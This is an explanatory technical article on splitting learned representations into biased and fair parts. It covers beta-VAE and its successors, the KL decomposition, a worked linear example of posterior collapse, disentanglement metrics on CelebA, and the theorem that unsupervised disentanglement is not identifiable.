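# Splitting learned representations into biased and fair parts: beta-VAE, its successors and their limits

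## What it means to split a representation into biased and fair parts

Most machine learning systems make their predictions in two stages. A neural network turns the input, such as a photograph, a medical scan or a row in a spreadsheet, into a fairly short list of numbers called a representation, and a classifier makes a prediction from that list. If the representation contains information about a person's sex or race, every classifier that works from it can use that information, even if no one intended it to. Fair representation learning tries to prevent this by removing whatever identifies a person's group and keeping as much as possible of the rest. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) takes this aim from a 2013 paper by Zemel and colleagues.

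One approach is to have the network put everything about sex or race into certain entries of the list and everything else into the remaining ones. Whoever later builds a classifier then drops the entries about sex or race.

A classifier that predicts from a photograph of a face whether the person is smiling, for example, should give an answer that doesn't depend on the person's sex. Researchers usually train such classifiers on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 pictures of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no attributes for each, including "Smiling" and "Male". Park and He (2026) point out in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* that "Male" records how somebody classified the person's appearance, not biological sex or self-identified gender, and that the dataset's documentation contains little information about who did the classifying. "Sex" in this example therefore means perceived sex.

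Classifiers trained to detect smiling also pick up cues unrelated to the smile. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) used a generative model to change attributes of a face such as makeup, stubble or hair colour, and the classifier's output changed even though the expression of the mouth looked nearly identical. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) opens with the same task and shows that smiling is associated with being female in an ordinarily trained network's representation of CelebA faces.

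### The autoencoder and its latent code

A colour photograph of 48 by 48 pixels consists of 6,912 numbers. An encoder is a neural network that compresses them into a latent code, a vector that may have only ten entries, called latent dimensions. A second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the photograph from the code. Together they form an autoencoder, which can be trained on unlabelled pictures because the correct output for the decoder is the original photograph.

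Factors of variation are properties that differ between examples and help to generate them, such as pose, lighting, age, hair colour and expression in photographs of faces. A code is disentangled if each latent dimension follows one factor, and entangled if the dimensions mix them. In a disentangled code of a face, adjusting one number would change the smile but nothing else in the picture.

Most methods that try to produce such codes start from the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Its encoder outputs a probability distribution for each photograph instead of a single point, with a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j for each latent dimension j. The vector of means is the mean code. The decoder receives a sampled code with entries μ_j + σ_j·ε_j, where ε_j is standard normal noise. This form keeps the randomness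 outside the network, so gradient descent can still adjust μ_j and σ_j.

Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, derive the training objective from a simple probabilistic model: nature draws a code z from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior, and then generates the photograph x from z. The usual prior is a standard normal distribution, in which all dimensions are independent of one another and each has mean 0 and variance 1. With q(z|x) for the encoder's distribution and p(x|z) for the decoder's, the loss for one photograph is

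loss(x) = −E[log p(x|z)] + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

where E averages over draws of z from q(z|x). The first term is the reconstruction error, which is large when the decoder rebuilds the picture badly. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution for this photograph lies from the prior. Minimising the sum maximises a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the photograph.

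For a normal distribution the KL term has a closed form, ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − log σ_j²). A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every photograph adds nothing to the loss, but it carries no information, since the decoder receives pure noise there. A dimension with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 for some photograph gives the decoder fairly precise information and adds about 3.8 nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). Using the dimension this way lowers the loss only if it improves the reconstruction by more than that. Neither term of the loss refers to sex, smiling or any other factor by name. Beta-VAE, a variant that multiplies the KL term by a number β greater than 1, raised the question of whether the factors nevertheless end up in separate dimensions.

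### Measuring dependence on sex

Fairness needs a measure of its own. Let s be the sensitive attribute, here perceived sex, let y be the target, here smiling or not, and let ŷ be the classifier's prediction of y. Demographic parity requires ŷ to be statistically independent of s. With two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, that means equal rates of positive predictions, and the demographic parity gap is the distance from equality:

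gap = | P(ŷ = 1 | s = female) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = male) |

Suppose a classifier of photographs predicts a smile for 120 of 200 women and 45 of 100 men. The rates are 0.60 and 0.45, so the gap is 0.15, or 15 percentage points. With more than two groups, researchers commonly report the largest gap between any two.

The gap does not depend on whether the predictions are correct. A classifier that labels images by coin toss has an expected gap of zero, and a perfect classifier can have a large one. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition* (2020) reports that 6,892 of 12,246 women (56.3%) and 3,094 of 7,714 men (40.1%) in CelebA's test images are labeled "smiling". These shares are the groups' base rates, so a classifier that reproduced every label would have a gap of 16.2 points. Equalized odds, another common criterion, compares the groups' error rates instead of their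 rates of positive predictions.

### The proposal and its two requirements

The proposal is to train an encoder whose latent code splits into a biased part, which holds the information about s, and a fair part, which holds none. The biased part is then deleted or overwritten with random noise, and every later classifier is trained only on the fair part.

*Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) argues for making the code fair instead of each classifier. If the fair part is independent of s, then any prediction computed from it is too, so demographic parity holds for any target, including those nobody had in mind when training the encoder. A company could predict smiling from the fair part this year and eyeglasses the next without repeating the fairness training. If the biased part has a separate dimension for each of several sensitive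 attributes, a user can also choose which to delete for each task, such as sex for one, age for another and both for a third.

The split works only if the representation encodes the sensitive factor in separate dimensions from the other factors, and someone knows which dimensions those are.

Reserving a block of dimensions for the sensitive attribute does not by itself separate that attribute from the rest of the representation. The mobility-prediction method in *FairDRL-ST* (2025) divides its latent code into a sensitive and a non-sensitive block, and gives the decoder the true sensitive attributes in place of the sensitive block. According to the paper, this design does not guarantee that the two blocks are disentangled, so the method adds a penalty to the loss that grows when a predictor can recover the sensitive attribute from the non-sensitive block.

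Separation is harder with faces because sex is not a single visible property. Park and He computed the correlations between CelebA's attributes. Wearing lipstick correlates with "Male" at −0.789 and heavy makeup at −0.667, and a clustering algorithm grouped "Male" with facial hair, neckties and signs of age. A code with one dimension each for lipstick, beards and sex would count as disentangled, but deleting the sex dimension would leave lipstick and beards, from which a classifier can guess the sex of most people in the dataset. The biased part therefore has to include everything that reveals sex, and some of that may be useful for predicting the target.

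The amount of information about a sensitive attribute, such as sex, that there is to remove varies with the kind of image. Jones and Glocker trained classifiers to tell male from female patients in medical images and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC was 0.980 and 0.986 on two collections of chest X-rays, and 0.642 on photographs of the back of the eye.

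Even a perfectly separated code does not show which dimensions to delete. An encoder trained without labels might return ten dimensions with one factor in each, in arbitrary order and without names. A user would then have to find the one for sex, either by changing one dimension at a time and looking at the faces that the decoder produces, or by comparing the dimensions with photographs labeled by sex. Creager and colleagues object that the dimensions of FactorVAE, one of beta-VAE's successors, may be independent of one another without predicting the sensitive attributes, which makes it hard for a user to edit the code along those attributes. Their own formal conditions require the fair part to be independent of the biased part and, separately, each biased dimension to have high mutual information with its sensitive attribute, meaning that the value of one reveals much about the value of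 the other.

Labels alone don't solve the problem either. A few hundred photographs labeled by sex are enough to find the dimension that follows sex most closely. But if the code is entangled, the other nine dimensions also contain some information about sex, which remains after that dimension is deleted.

### Levels of supervision

Methods differ greatly in what they need to know about the factors while the encoder trains.

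| Level | What the method has besides the inputs | In the smiling example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Photographs only |
| Weak supervision | Indirect information about factors, without labels | Pairs of photographs that share most factors, such as the same person with two expressions |
| A few labels | True values of some factors for a small share of examples | Perceived sex for a few hundred faces |
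| Full sensitive labels | The sensitive attribute for every training example | The "Male" entry for every training photograph |

Training a smiling classifier requires photographs with smiling labels, even if the encoder was trained without them. *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Abbati and colleagues, 2019) describes the strictest arrangement, in which the encoder trains on the inputs alone, the later classifier trains with target labels, and neither step uses the sensitive attribute. The methods of Creager and colleagues and of Shkabrii and colleagues do use sensitive labels in training, but they don't need them to classify a new face.

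The quality of the sensitive labels matters as well as their number. Shkabrii and colleagues, who call their two parts the Fair Space and the Sensitive Space, tested this on CelebA with the label "Attractive" as the target and sex as the sensitive attribute. Ordinary training gave a demographic parity gap of 52.8 points, and their method with complete sex labels reduced it to 18.3. With 30% of the sex labels missing, the gap rose only to 28.0. With 30% of the labels wrong instead, the method gave no improvement over ordinary training.

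### Why the labels are often missing

The most obvious reason for missing labels is cost. CelebA has 40 attributes for each of 202,599 pictures, or about 8.1 million labels, and many image collections are far larger. Locatello and colleagues also cite privacy, which may keep an organisation from recording sensitive attributes at all, and Creager and colleagues add that the law restricts collecting them.

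In the European Union, information on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions or health belongs to special categories of personal data, which an organisation may process only on particular legal grounds. According to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from the privacy association IAPP, amendments to the EU's AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 extend those grounds to cases where processing sensitive data is strictly necessary to detect and reduce bias. In January 2026, while the change was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities asked for a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, the National Law Review reported. Developers in Europe now have more room to use sensitive labels for this purpose, but only as an exception that they have to justify.

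A method that needed no sensitive labels would avoid all of this. Locatello and colleagues suggest that it might also protect against bias from factors that nobody had thought to list. They explain how such a method could work without finding the biased part. If one block of the code depends only on the target, another depends only on the sensitive attribute, and the target and attribute are independent, then the sensitive block carries no information about the target and the best possible classifier ignores it. However, they also found that the codes unsupervised methods produce in practice can still lead to unfair predictions.

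The argument also depends heavily on independence, and in CelebA the smiling label is not independent of sex. Women in the test images are 16 percentage points more likely than men to have that label. When a blurred mouth makes the label uncertain, a classifier can improve its prediction by using the dimension for sex, and ordinary training for accuracy rewards this.

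## How beta-VAE and its successors shape the latent code

Higgins and colleagues, who proposed beta-VAE in 2016, changed only the weight of the KL term in the ordinary loss:

loss(x) = −E[log p(x|z)] + β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

With β = 1, beta-VAE is the ordinary VAE. With β = 4, a dimension whose KL term adds 3.8 nats to the ordinary loss adds 15.2 instead, so it must improve reconstruction four times as much to be worth using. The weight β is the same for every dimension, whatever it encodes.

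*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) describes each latent dimension as a noisy channel between encoder and decoder. The KL term, averaged over the dataset, is an upper bound on the information these channels carry per photograph. The encoder can lower this term by moving the means towards 0 or increasing the standard deviations. Both changes make the distributions for different photographs overlap more, so the decoder sometimes receives a code that fits the wrong photograph better than the right one. These mix-ups increase the reconstruction error least if photographs with neighbouring codes look alike. A high β therefore favours codes in which a small step along a dimension changes the picture only slightly.

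One experiment used images of a single blurred spot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four latent dimensions, and at some points a small step along one dimension made the spot jump or split in two. A beta-VAE with β = 150 used two dimensions, and the spot moved smoothly as either one changed.

Smoothness alone doesn't explain why a dimension would follow one factor instead of a mixture of two. Burgess and colleagues hypothesize that factors separate because some improve the reconstruction more than others, so the best code records them more precisely. The encoder has one standard deviation per dimension and cannot correlate the noise between dimensions, so it can give two factors different precision only by putting them in different dimensions. How well this works depends on the data. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021),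 in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, attribute much of the success to a convenient structure in the standard test datasets.

Raising β makes reconstructions worse. On CelebA faces, Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) measured a reconstruction error per pixel of 0.088 for an ordinary VAE and 0.157 for a beta-VAE with β = 32 (*Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*).

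### Three terms inside the KL penalty

The successors of beta-VAE try to keep the benefit and avoid some of the cost by penalising only part of the KL term. To see the parts, average the term over the whole dataset. Let q(z) be the aggregate posterior, the distribution of sampled codes that results from picking a photograph at random and encoding it, and let q(z_j) be the distribution of its j-th dimension alone. Because the prior is a product of independent distributions, the logarithm inside the KL term splits into three pieces:

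log [ q(z|x) / p(z) ] = log [ q(z|x) / q(z) ] + log [ q(z) / ∏_j q(z_j) ] + Σ_j log [ q(z_j) / p(z_j) ]

The quantities added on the right cancel one another. Averaging each piece over photographs and codes gives the decomposition in Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*:

average KL = I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ‖ ∏_j q(z_j) ) + Σ_j KL( q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j) )

I(x; z) is the mutual information between photograph and code, which is the amount of information, in nats, that the sampled code carries about which photograph it came from. The middle term is the total correlation, which is zero exactly when the latent dimensions are statistically independent across the dataset. For two jointly normal dimensions with correlation ρ, it equals −½ log(1 − ρ²), so a correlation of 0.8 gives 0.51 nats. The last term, the dimension-wise KL, measures how far each dimension's distribution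 is from the standard normal prior.

Beta-VAE multiplies all three parts of the KL term by β: the mutual information between input and code, the total correlation, and the dimension-wise KL. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, argue that the extra penalty on mutual information may be neither necessary nor desirable, since it removes information the decoder needs. Chen and colleagues go further and credit beta-VAE's success to the total correlation term alone.

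However, Kim and Mnih call a low total correlation necessary but not sufficient for meaningful disentangling, because an encoder that outputs the prior for every photograph has a total correlation of zero even though its code contains no information about the photograph.

The penalty can also discourage a good code. If two factors are correlated in the data, a code that gives each its own dimension has a positive total correlation, which training can reduce by mixing the factors. Kumar and colleagues describe this as an open difficulty, citing beards and sex in CelebA as an example, and note that such correlations make the goal of disentanglement less well defined.

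### What each successor penalises

Burgess and colleagues kept the whole KL term but controlled its size. Their objective, which later papers call AnnealedVAE, replaces β · KL with γ · |KL − C|. The target C starts near zero and rises during training, and a large γ keeps the KL term close to C, so the code starts with almost no capacity and gains it gradually.

Burgess and colleagues tested the idea on dSprites, a synthetic dataset of 737,280 images of white shapes on a black background, one for each combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 rotations and 32 positions along each axis. They raised C from 0.5 to 25 nats in a simplified model. Below about 5 nats, the model encoded only position, and at around 6 it began to encode size. The reconstructions showed the right size at 7.3 nats, the right shape at 15.4 and the right rotation at 23.8. This model received the true factors as its input,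 so the experiment shows the order in which a limited code takes up factors, but not whether an encoder can find them in images.

FactorVAE, the method of Kim and Mnih, leaves the ordinary VAE loss as it is and adds γ times the total correlation. Nobody can compute that term directly during training, because q(z) is a mixture with one component for every photograph in the dataset. FactorVAE estimates it with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell two kinds of codes apart:

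1. The encoder produces a batch of ordinary sampled codes.
2. For a second batch, the algorithm shuffles each latent dimension separately across the photographs. A shuffled code may have its first entry from one face and its second from another, so each dimension keeps its own distribution but loses its dependence on the rest.
3. The discriminator outputs the probability D(z) that a code is an ordinary one.
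4. The average of log [ D(z) / (1 − D(z)) ] over ordinary codes estimates the total correlation, and the encoder trains to lower it.

If even a strong discriminator does no better than chance, the dimensions are independent. Creager and colleagues later reused this discriminator in a method that adds sensitive labels.

Beta-TCVAE, from Chen and colleagues, puts separate weights on mutual information, total correlation and dimension-wise KL. In practice it raises only β, the weight on total correlation, and sets the other two to 1, which makes its objective equivalent to FactorVAE's with γ = β − 1.

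What differs is the estimate. Beta-TCVAE computes log q(z) from the current minibatch and needs no second network. For a code z_i from photograph i in a batch of M, drawn from a dataset of N, it uses

log q(z_i) ≈ log [ (1 / NM) · Σ_j q(z_i | x_j) ]

where the sum runs over the batch and includes photograph i itself. Without that photograph, the estimate would nearly always miss the one component of the mixture that gives z_i a high probability. The estimate is biased, since its expected value is a lower bound on the true one. In experiments on dSprites and synthetic 3D faces, Chen and colleagues found that beta-TCVAE gave more disentangled codes than beta-VAE for the same quality of the generative model. Removing the mutual information penalty altogether made no significant difference.

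Kumar and colleagues penalised covariances, which can be estimated from a minibatch with little computation, instead of estimating a total correlation. Their DIP-VAE (for "disentangled inferred prior") uses the fact that the covariance matrix of the sampled code is the sum of two matrices, the average of the encoder's variances and the covariance of the mean code. DIP-VAE-I pushes the covariance of the mean code towards the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. DIP-VAE-II does the same to the covariance of the sampled code.

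With DIP-VAE-II, a dimension can satisfy the penalty by being pure noise with variance 1, whereas DIP-VAE-I keeps every dimension active. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend DIP-VAE-II when the data has fewer factors than the model has latent dimensions, because DIP-VAE-I may then split one factor across several dimensions. Both versions control only covariances, so two dimensions with zero covariance can still depend on each other.

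| Method | Change to the ordinary VAE loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | Multiplies the KL term by β | Mutual information, total correlation and dimension-wise KL alike |
| AnnealedVAE | Replaces the KL term with γ times its distance from a rising target C | Any departure of the total KL from the target |
| FactorVAE | Adds γ times the total correlation, estimated with a discriminator | Total correlation |
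| Beta-TCVAE | Adds β − 1 times the total correlation, estimated from the minibatch | Total correlation |
| DIP-VAE-I | Adds the squared differences between the covariance of the mean code and the identity matrix | Correlated mean codes, and variances other than 1 |
| DIP-VAE-II | Adds the same differences for the sampled code | Correlated sampled codes, and variances other than 1 |

*Disentangling Granularity* (2025) breaks the total correlation into smaller parts. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) uses one penalty to control how much information passes through the code and another for how that information is arranged across the dimensions.

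These objectives, like the ordinary VAE loss, do not include the sensitive attribute s or the target y. If sex ends up in its own latent dimension, that is a by-product of how sex affects the pixels.

### A worked example with three factors

A small, exactly solvable model shows what this means for a sensitive factor. Suppose the encoder and decoder are linear, and the data are normally distributed along a few perpendicular directions, one for each factor. Let L be the variance a factor contributes to the data, and let v be the noise variance of the decoder's distribution p(x|z), so a squared reconstruction error of e adds e/(2v) nats to the loss.

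If the code carries R nats about a factor, the decoder can reduce the average squared error along that direction from L to L·e^(−2R), but no further. The factor's contribution to the loss is then

L·e^(−2R) / (2v) + β·R

The slope of this expression in R is β − (L/v)·e^(−2R). At R = 0 it equals β − L/v. If L is at most βv, the slope is never negative, so even the first fraction of a nat costs more than it saves and the best choice is R = 0. If L is greater than βv, the loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which gives

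R = ½ log( L / (βv) )

In *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, Wang and Ziyin (2022) derived the same threshold by finding the global minimum of a linear model whose dimensions are all trained together. In a surviving dimension, the encoder's noise has variance βv/L and the mean code has variance 1 − βv/L. Putting these into the closed form of the KL term gives the same ½ log(L/(βv)). For a dimension below the threshold, the encoder outputs the prior for every input, which researchers call posterior collapse.

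Take three factors of a face photograph with variances of 4, 1 and 0.3, and a decoder noise variance of 0.1. The background's brightness might contribute the 4, the direction of the head the 1, and stubble the 0.3. The code then carries the following number of nats about each:

| β | Background (L = 4) | Head direction (L = 1) | Stubble (L = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
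| 4 | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 4 the threshold βv is 0.4, and stubble drops out of the code. If stubble were the only sign of sex in these pictures, no classifier trained on the code could use sex, and removing that information would have required no labels.

But the sensitive factor has vanished from the code rather than been isolated in it, so there is no biased part to delete, and a user who needs the factor for another task cannot get it back. Whether a factor vanishes also depends only on its variance in pixels. Suppose that long hair, which covers much of the picture, reveals sex and contributes a variance of 4, while the smile moves a few pixels around the mouth and contributes 0.3. Then β = 4 removes the smile and keeps 1.15 nats about sex. Wang and Ziyin point out that a partial collapse can be useful because it filters out weak directions as noise, but a weak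 direction may also be the target.

The other methods treat the weak factor differently from beta-VAE. In this model the mean code's variance and the encoder's noise add up to 1 in every dimension, so the aggregate posterior already matches the prior. Total correlation and dimension-wise KL are therefore both zero even at β = 1, and the whole KL term is mutual information. Raising β only removes information, without making the dimensions more independent. FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE would keep the 0.55 nats about stubble at any setting, because the total correlation they penalise is already zero. DIP-VAE-I counteracts the loss of weak factors by pulling the variance of the mean code, which is 0.67 for stubble at β = 1, up towards 1.

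The linear model also gives a first answer to whether the surviving factors end up in separate dimensions. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) proved in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that at the global optimum each dimension follows one principal component (one of the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most), provided that no two components have equal variance. This requires the encoder to learn a standard deviation for each dimension. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023) show in *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* that if all the standard deviations are fixed at the same value, the surviving directions can be rotated across the whole code without changing the loss, so every dimension may hold a mixture. Principal components match the factors only when the factors lie along them, as they do here by construction. If sex and smiling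 contributed equal variance, a code that mixed them equally in both of its dimensions would have the same loss as one that separated them.

### From the linear model to trained networks

Since β and v enter the threshold only as a product, a value of β means little without the decoder's noise and the scale of the pixels. Lucas and colleagues extend this to deep networks with a normally distributed decoder output, showing that for any β, some combination of noise variance and learning rate produces identical updates. This helps explain why published values of β range from 4 to 250, according to Kumar and colleagues, and why a good value for one dataset can't be carried over to another.

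The thresholds predict collapse fairly well in small nonlinear networks. Wang and Ziyin trained beta-VAEs with five latent dimensions on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, with v = 1. Based on the variances of the data, dimensions were predicted to collapse at β = 2.57, 2.84, 3.25, 3.74 and 5.12. As β passed these values, the generated digits became blurrier and more alike, and at a β of around 5 the model produced the same image every time. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), all eight latent dimensions of a convolutional beta-VAE collapsed above a β of about 22.

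In deeper networks, training can also end in collapse even though the best solution would avoid it. *λ-VAE* (2026) compares the gradients of the reconstruction error and the KL term with respect to each dimension's standard deviation. A dimension collapses back to the prior when its reconstruction gradient becomes too small relative to its KL gradient.

Faces show the same fading, in a milder form. Kumar and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the mean codes of CelebA photographs for each attribute. Its accuracy was as follows for "Male" and for "Mouth slightly open", an attribute closely related to smiling:

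| Model | "Male" | "Mouth slightly open" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 83.9% | 76.3% |
| Beta-VAE, β = 4 | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Beta-VAE, β = 8 | 80.5% | 73.1% |
| DIP-VAE-I | 85.9% | 75.9% |

Raising β from 1 to 8 lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on sex and 3.2 points on the mouth, so the penalty did not single out the sensitive attribute. The remaining 80.5% accuracy on sex is also far above the 60% or so that a classifier would reach by always answering "female". DIP-VAE-I, which separates the factors better than an ordinary VAE by Kumar and colleagues' own measure, made sex easier to predict from the code as a whole. This is not a defect in a method meant to preserve information, but fairness then depends entirely on finding and deleting the right dimensions.

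### The mean code and the sampled code

Most of these methods penalize the sampled code, but people who use the encoder afterwards usually take the mean code, which has no noise and can behave very differently.

In the linear example at β = 2, the sampled code carries only 0.20 nats of information about stubble. The mean code has a variance of just 0.33 in that dimension, but the dimension is an exact, rescaled copy of the factor, so a classifier trained on mean codes can recover stubble perfectly. The information disappears from the mean code only when the dimension collapses completely.

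Noise can make sampled latent dimensions nearly independent even when their means are strongly correlated. Suppose the means of two dimensions each have variance 0.1 and are correlated at 0.9, and independent noise raises the variance of each sampled dimension to 1. The sampled dimensions then have a correlation of only 0.09 and a total correlation of 0.004 nats, while the means have a total correlation of 0.83 nats.

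In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) encoded 10,000 images with each of their trained models, fitted a normal distribution to the codes and computed its total correlation. For beta-VAE and beta-TCVAE, a stronger penalty lowered the total correlation of the sampled code on every dataset but substantially raised that of the mean code. The mean code's total correlation also rose for FactorVAE, but less. Only DIP-VAE-I kept it consistently low, as expected, since that method penalises the mean code's covariance directly. Because the fitted normal distribution captures only linear dependence, a low total correlation doesn't prove independence, but a high one is strong evidence against it.

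To make a beta-VAE's mean code fair, someone might delete the dimension that follows sex. The remaining dimensions may still reveal sex because they are correlated with the deleted one, even though the training loss indicated that the dimensions were nearly independent.

### Scores for disentanglement

Researchers compare methods by giving their codes disentanglement scores, most of which run from 0 to 1. Six of these scores appear repeatedly in the fairness experiments. In the 2020 study, Locatello and colleagues computed all six from the mean code.

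| Score | How it works |
|---|---|
| Beta-VAE score | Take pairs of images that share the value of one factor and differ in the rest, and average the absolute differences between their codes. The score is the accuracy of a linear classifier that guesses from these averages which factor was shared. |
| FactorVAE score | Take a batch of images that share the value of one factor and find the dimension that varies least, relative to its usual variation. The score is the accuracy of a majority vote that guesses the shared factor from that dimension. |
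| MIG (mutual information gap) | For each factor, find the two dimensions with the most mutual information with it, take the difference, and divide by the factor's entropy. Average over factors. |
| SAP (separated attribute predictability) | For each factor, predict its value from one dimension at a time and take the difference in accuracy between the two best dimensions. Average over factors. |
| Modularity | For each dimension, check how far its mutual information is concentrated on a single factor. Average over dimensions. |
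| DCI Disentanglement | Train a model to predict each factor from the whole code and record how important each dimension is. A dimension scores high if its importance is concentrated on one factor. Average over dimensions, weighted by importance. |

"DCI" stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Completeness, the second grade in that family, is high when each factor is concentrated in one dimension.

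MIG and SAP fall when a factor is spread over several dimensions, while Modularity and DCI Disentanglement fall when a dimension mixes several factors. A fairness split needs to avoid both problems, because deleting one of several dimensions that encode sex leaves information about sex behind, and deleting a dimension that mixes sex with smiling also removes information about smiling.

Disentanglement scores can also mislead. Kim and Mnih trained a beta-VAE on dSprites that encoded position and size but ignored rotation, and it still got a perfect beta-VAE score. The classifier had learned to guess the missing factor whenever none of the others was constant, so Kim and Mnih designed the FactorVAE score to fix this flaw. Also on dSprites, Kumar and colleagues found that DIP-VAE-I beat a beta-VAE with β = 60 on the beta-VAE score, 98.7 to 95.7, although the decoded images showed better separation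 for the beta-VAE. The beta-VAE also had the higher SAP score, 0.55 to 0.19.

MIG has two weaknesses that matter more for fairness than for comparing methods. It averages over factors, so a code with a gap of 0.9 for four factors and 0 for sex still scores 0.72. It also uses only the two most informative dimensions for each factor. If one dimension holds 60% of the information about sex and each of nine others holds 10%, the gap is still 0.5, although a classifier that combines the nine may predict sex quite well.

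All six scores need the true factors. The beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores need images in which one factor is held fixed while the others vary, and the rest need the value of every factor for each image. Synthetic datasets such as dSprites provide both because a program drew the pictures. CelebA's labels leave out lighting and many other factors. Kim and Mnih note that without known factors, the only option is to change one latent dimension at a time and look at the results, which is slow and subjective. They call for a reliable score that needs no labels.

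Choosing β also requires the true factors. In *L-VAE*, Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural (2025) trained beta-VAEs with many settings on four synthetic or staged datasets. Raising β from 1 to 2 improved the beta-VAE score on dSprites. On MPI3D, a set of images of a robotic arm, values below 1 tended to give both better scores and better reconstructions, and on Isaac3D the score fell as β rose. Their method learns the weight of the KL term along with the network. It came first or second in most comparisons, but those comparisons also required the true factors. Someone with unlabelled face photographs could train a beta-VAE at ten values of β but would have no score for judging which of the ten codes, if any, separates sex from smiling.

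## What theory says about separating factors without labels

A beta-VAE that separates sex from smiling and another that mixes them may rebuild face photographs equally well. Theorists therefore ask whether unlabelled photographs determine the separated code at all. Factors are identifiable if every model that fits the data and meets the stated assumptions recovers the same factors, apart from their order and scale. Without identifiability, more photographs don't help, because wrong codes fit any number of them as well as the right one does.

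### A rotation that leaves the data unchanged

Suppose that faces vary in only two factors, s for how feminine a face looks and t for how broadly the person smiles, and that the two are independent and standard normal. Their joint density is

p(s, t) = (1/2π) · exp( −(s² + t²) / 2 )

This density depends only on the distance from the origin, so turning the plane around the origin leaves it unchanged. A turn of 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

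u = (s − t) / √2
w = (s + t) / √2

The variables u and w are also independent and standard normal. For any decoder that draws faces from s and t, a second decoder can turn u and w back into s and t and draw the same faces. Both models generate the same photographs with the same probabilities. Total correlation and dimension-wise KL are zero for both codes, so penalising them favours neither code.

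For fairness, however, the two codes are very different. Both u and w have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with s, so a user who takes u for the sex dimension and deletes it still leaves information about s in w. If the two groups are the faces with s above 0 and those with s below 0, someone who knows only whether w is positive can guess the group correctly 75% of the time.

In this example, deleting u makes the classifier less fair. With both coordinates, a classifier for smiling can compute t = (w − u)/√2 exactly, and it predicts a smile for 50% of each group. With w alone, the best classifier predicts a smile whenever w is positive, which happens for 75% of one group and 25% of the other. The demographic parity gap is then 50 points, even though smiling and sex are independent.

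### The impossibility theorem

The normal distribution makes the example simple, but the problem does not depend on it. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one transformations that leave the joint distribution of the factors unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every old one. Their proof constructs these transformations in four steps:

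1. Replace each factor's value with its quantile, the share of the population that has a lower value. The quantiles are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each quantile with the standard normal value that has the same quantile.
3. Multiply the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix (one that only rotates or reflects) with no zero entries.
4. Reverse step 2 and then step 1, so that each coordinate has its original distribution again.

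A face at the 90th percentile for head angle and the 50th for brightness has standard normal values of 1.28 and 0. Rotating the point (1.28, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.91, 0.91), and converting back to percentiles puts both values at the 82nd. The new code describes the face as (0.82, 0.82) instead of (0.90, 0.50), and across all faces its two entries are as independent as the original ones.

For step 3, Locatello and colleagues use the matrix I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a unit vector whose first entry is √α. Each α between 0 and 0.5 gives a different code. With two factors and α = 0.1, the rows of the matrix are (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8). Deleting the first coordinate leaves the second, which has a correlation of −0.6 with the first factor before step 4.

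An unsupervised method receives only the photographs, so it returns the same code whichever set of factors generated them. If the code matches one set perfectly, it is completely entangled with respect to the other.

The theorem covers arbitrary generative models, but real data may have structure that a method can exploit, so Locatello and colleagues stress that separating factors may still be possible in practice. The model needs an inductive bias that makes training prefer some of the equally good solutions, and the dataset needs a matching one so that the preferred solutions recover the true factors. The theorem assumes independent factors, but Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

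### The ancestor in independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover separate sources from mixtures, such as individual voices from several microphones in a room. In the linear version, each observation is a weighted sum of the sources. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023) review the theory in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning*. If the sources are independent and at most one of them is normal, mixing them makes the components dependent, so a method that searches for independent components finds the true sources up to order, sign and scale. Two or more normal sources can be rotated and remain independent, as in the example of s and t, so this method can't identify them.

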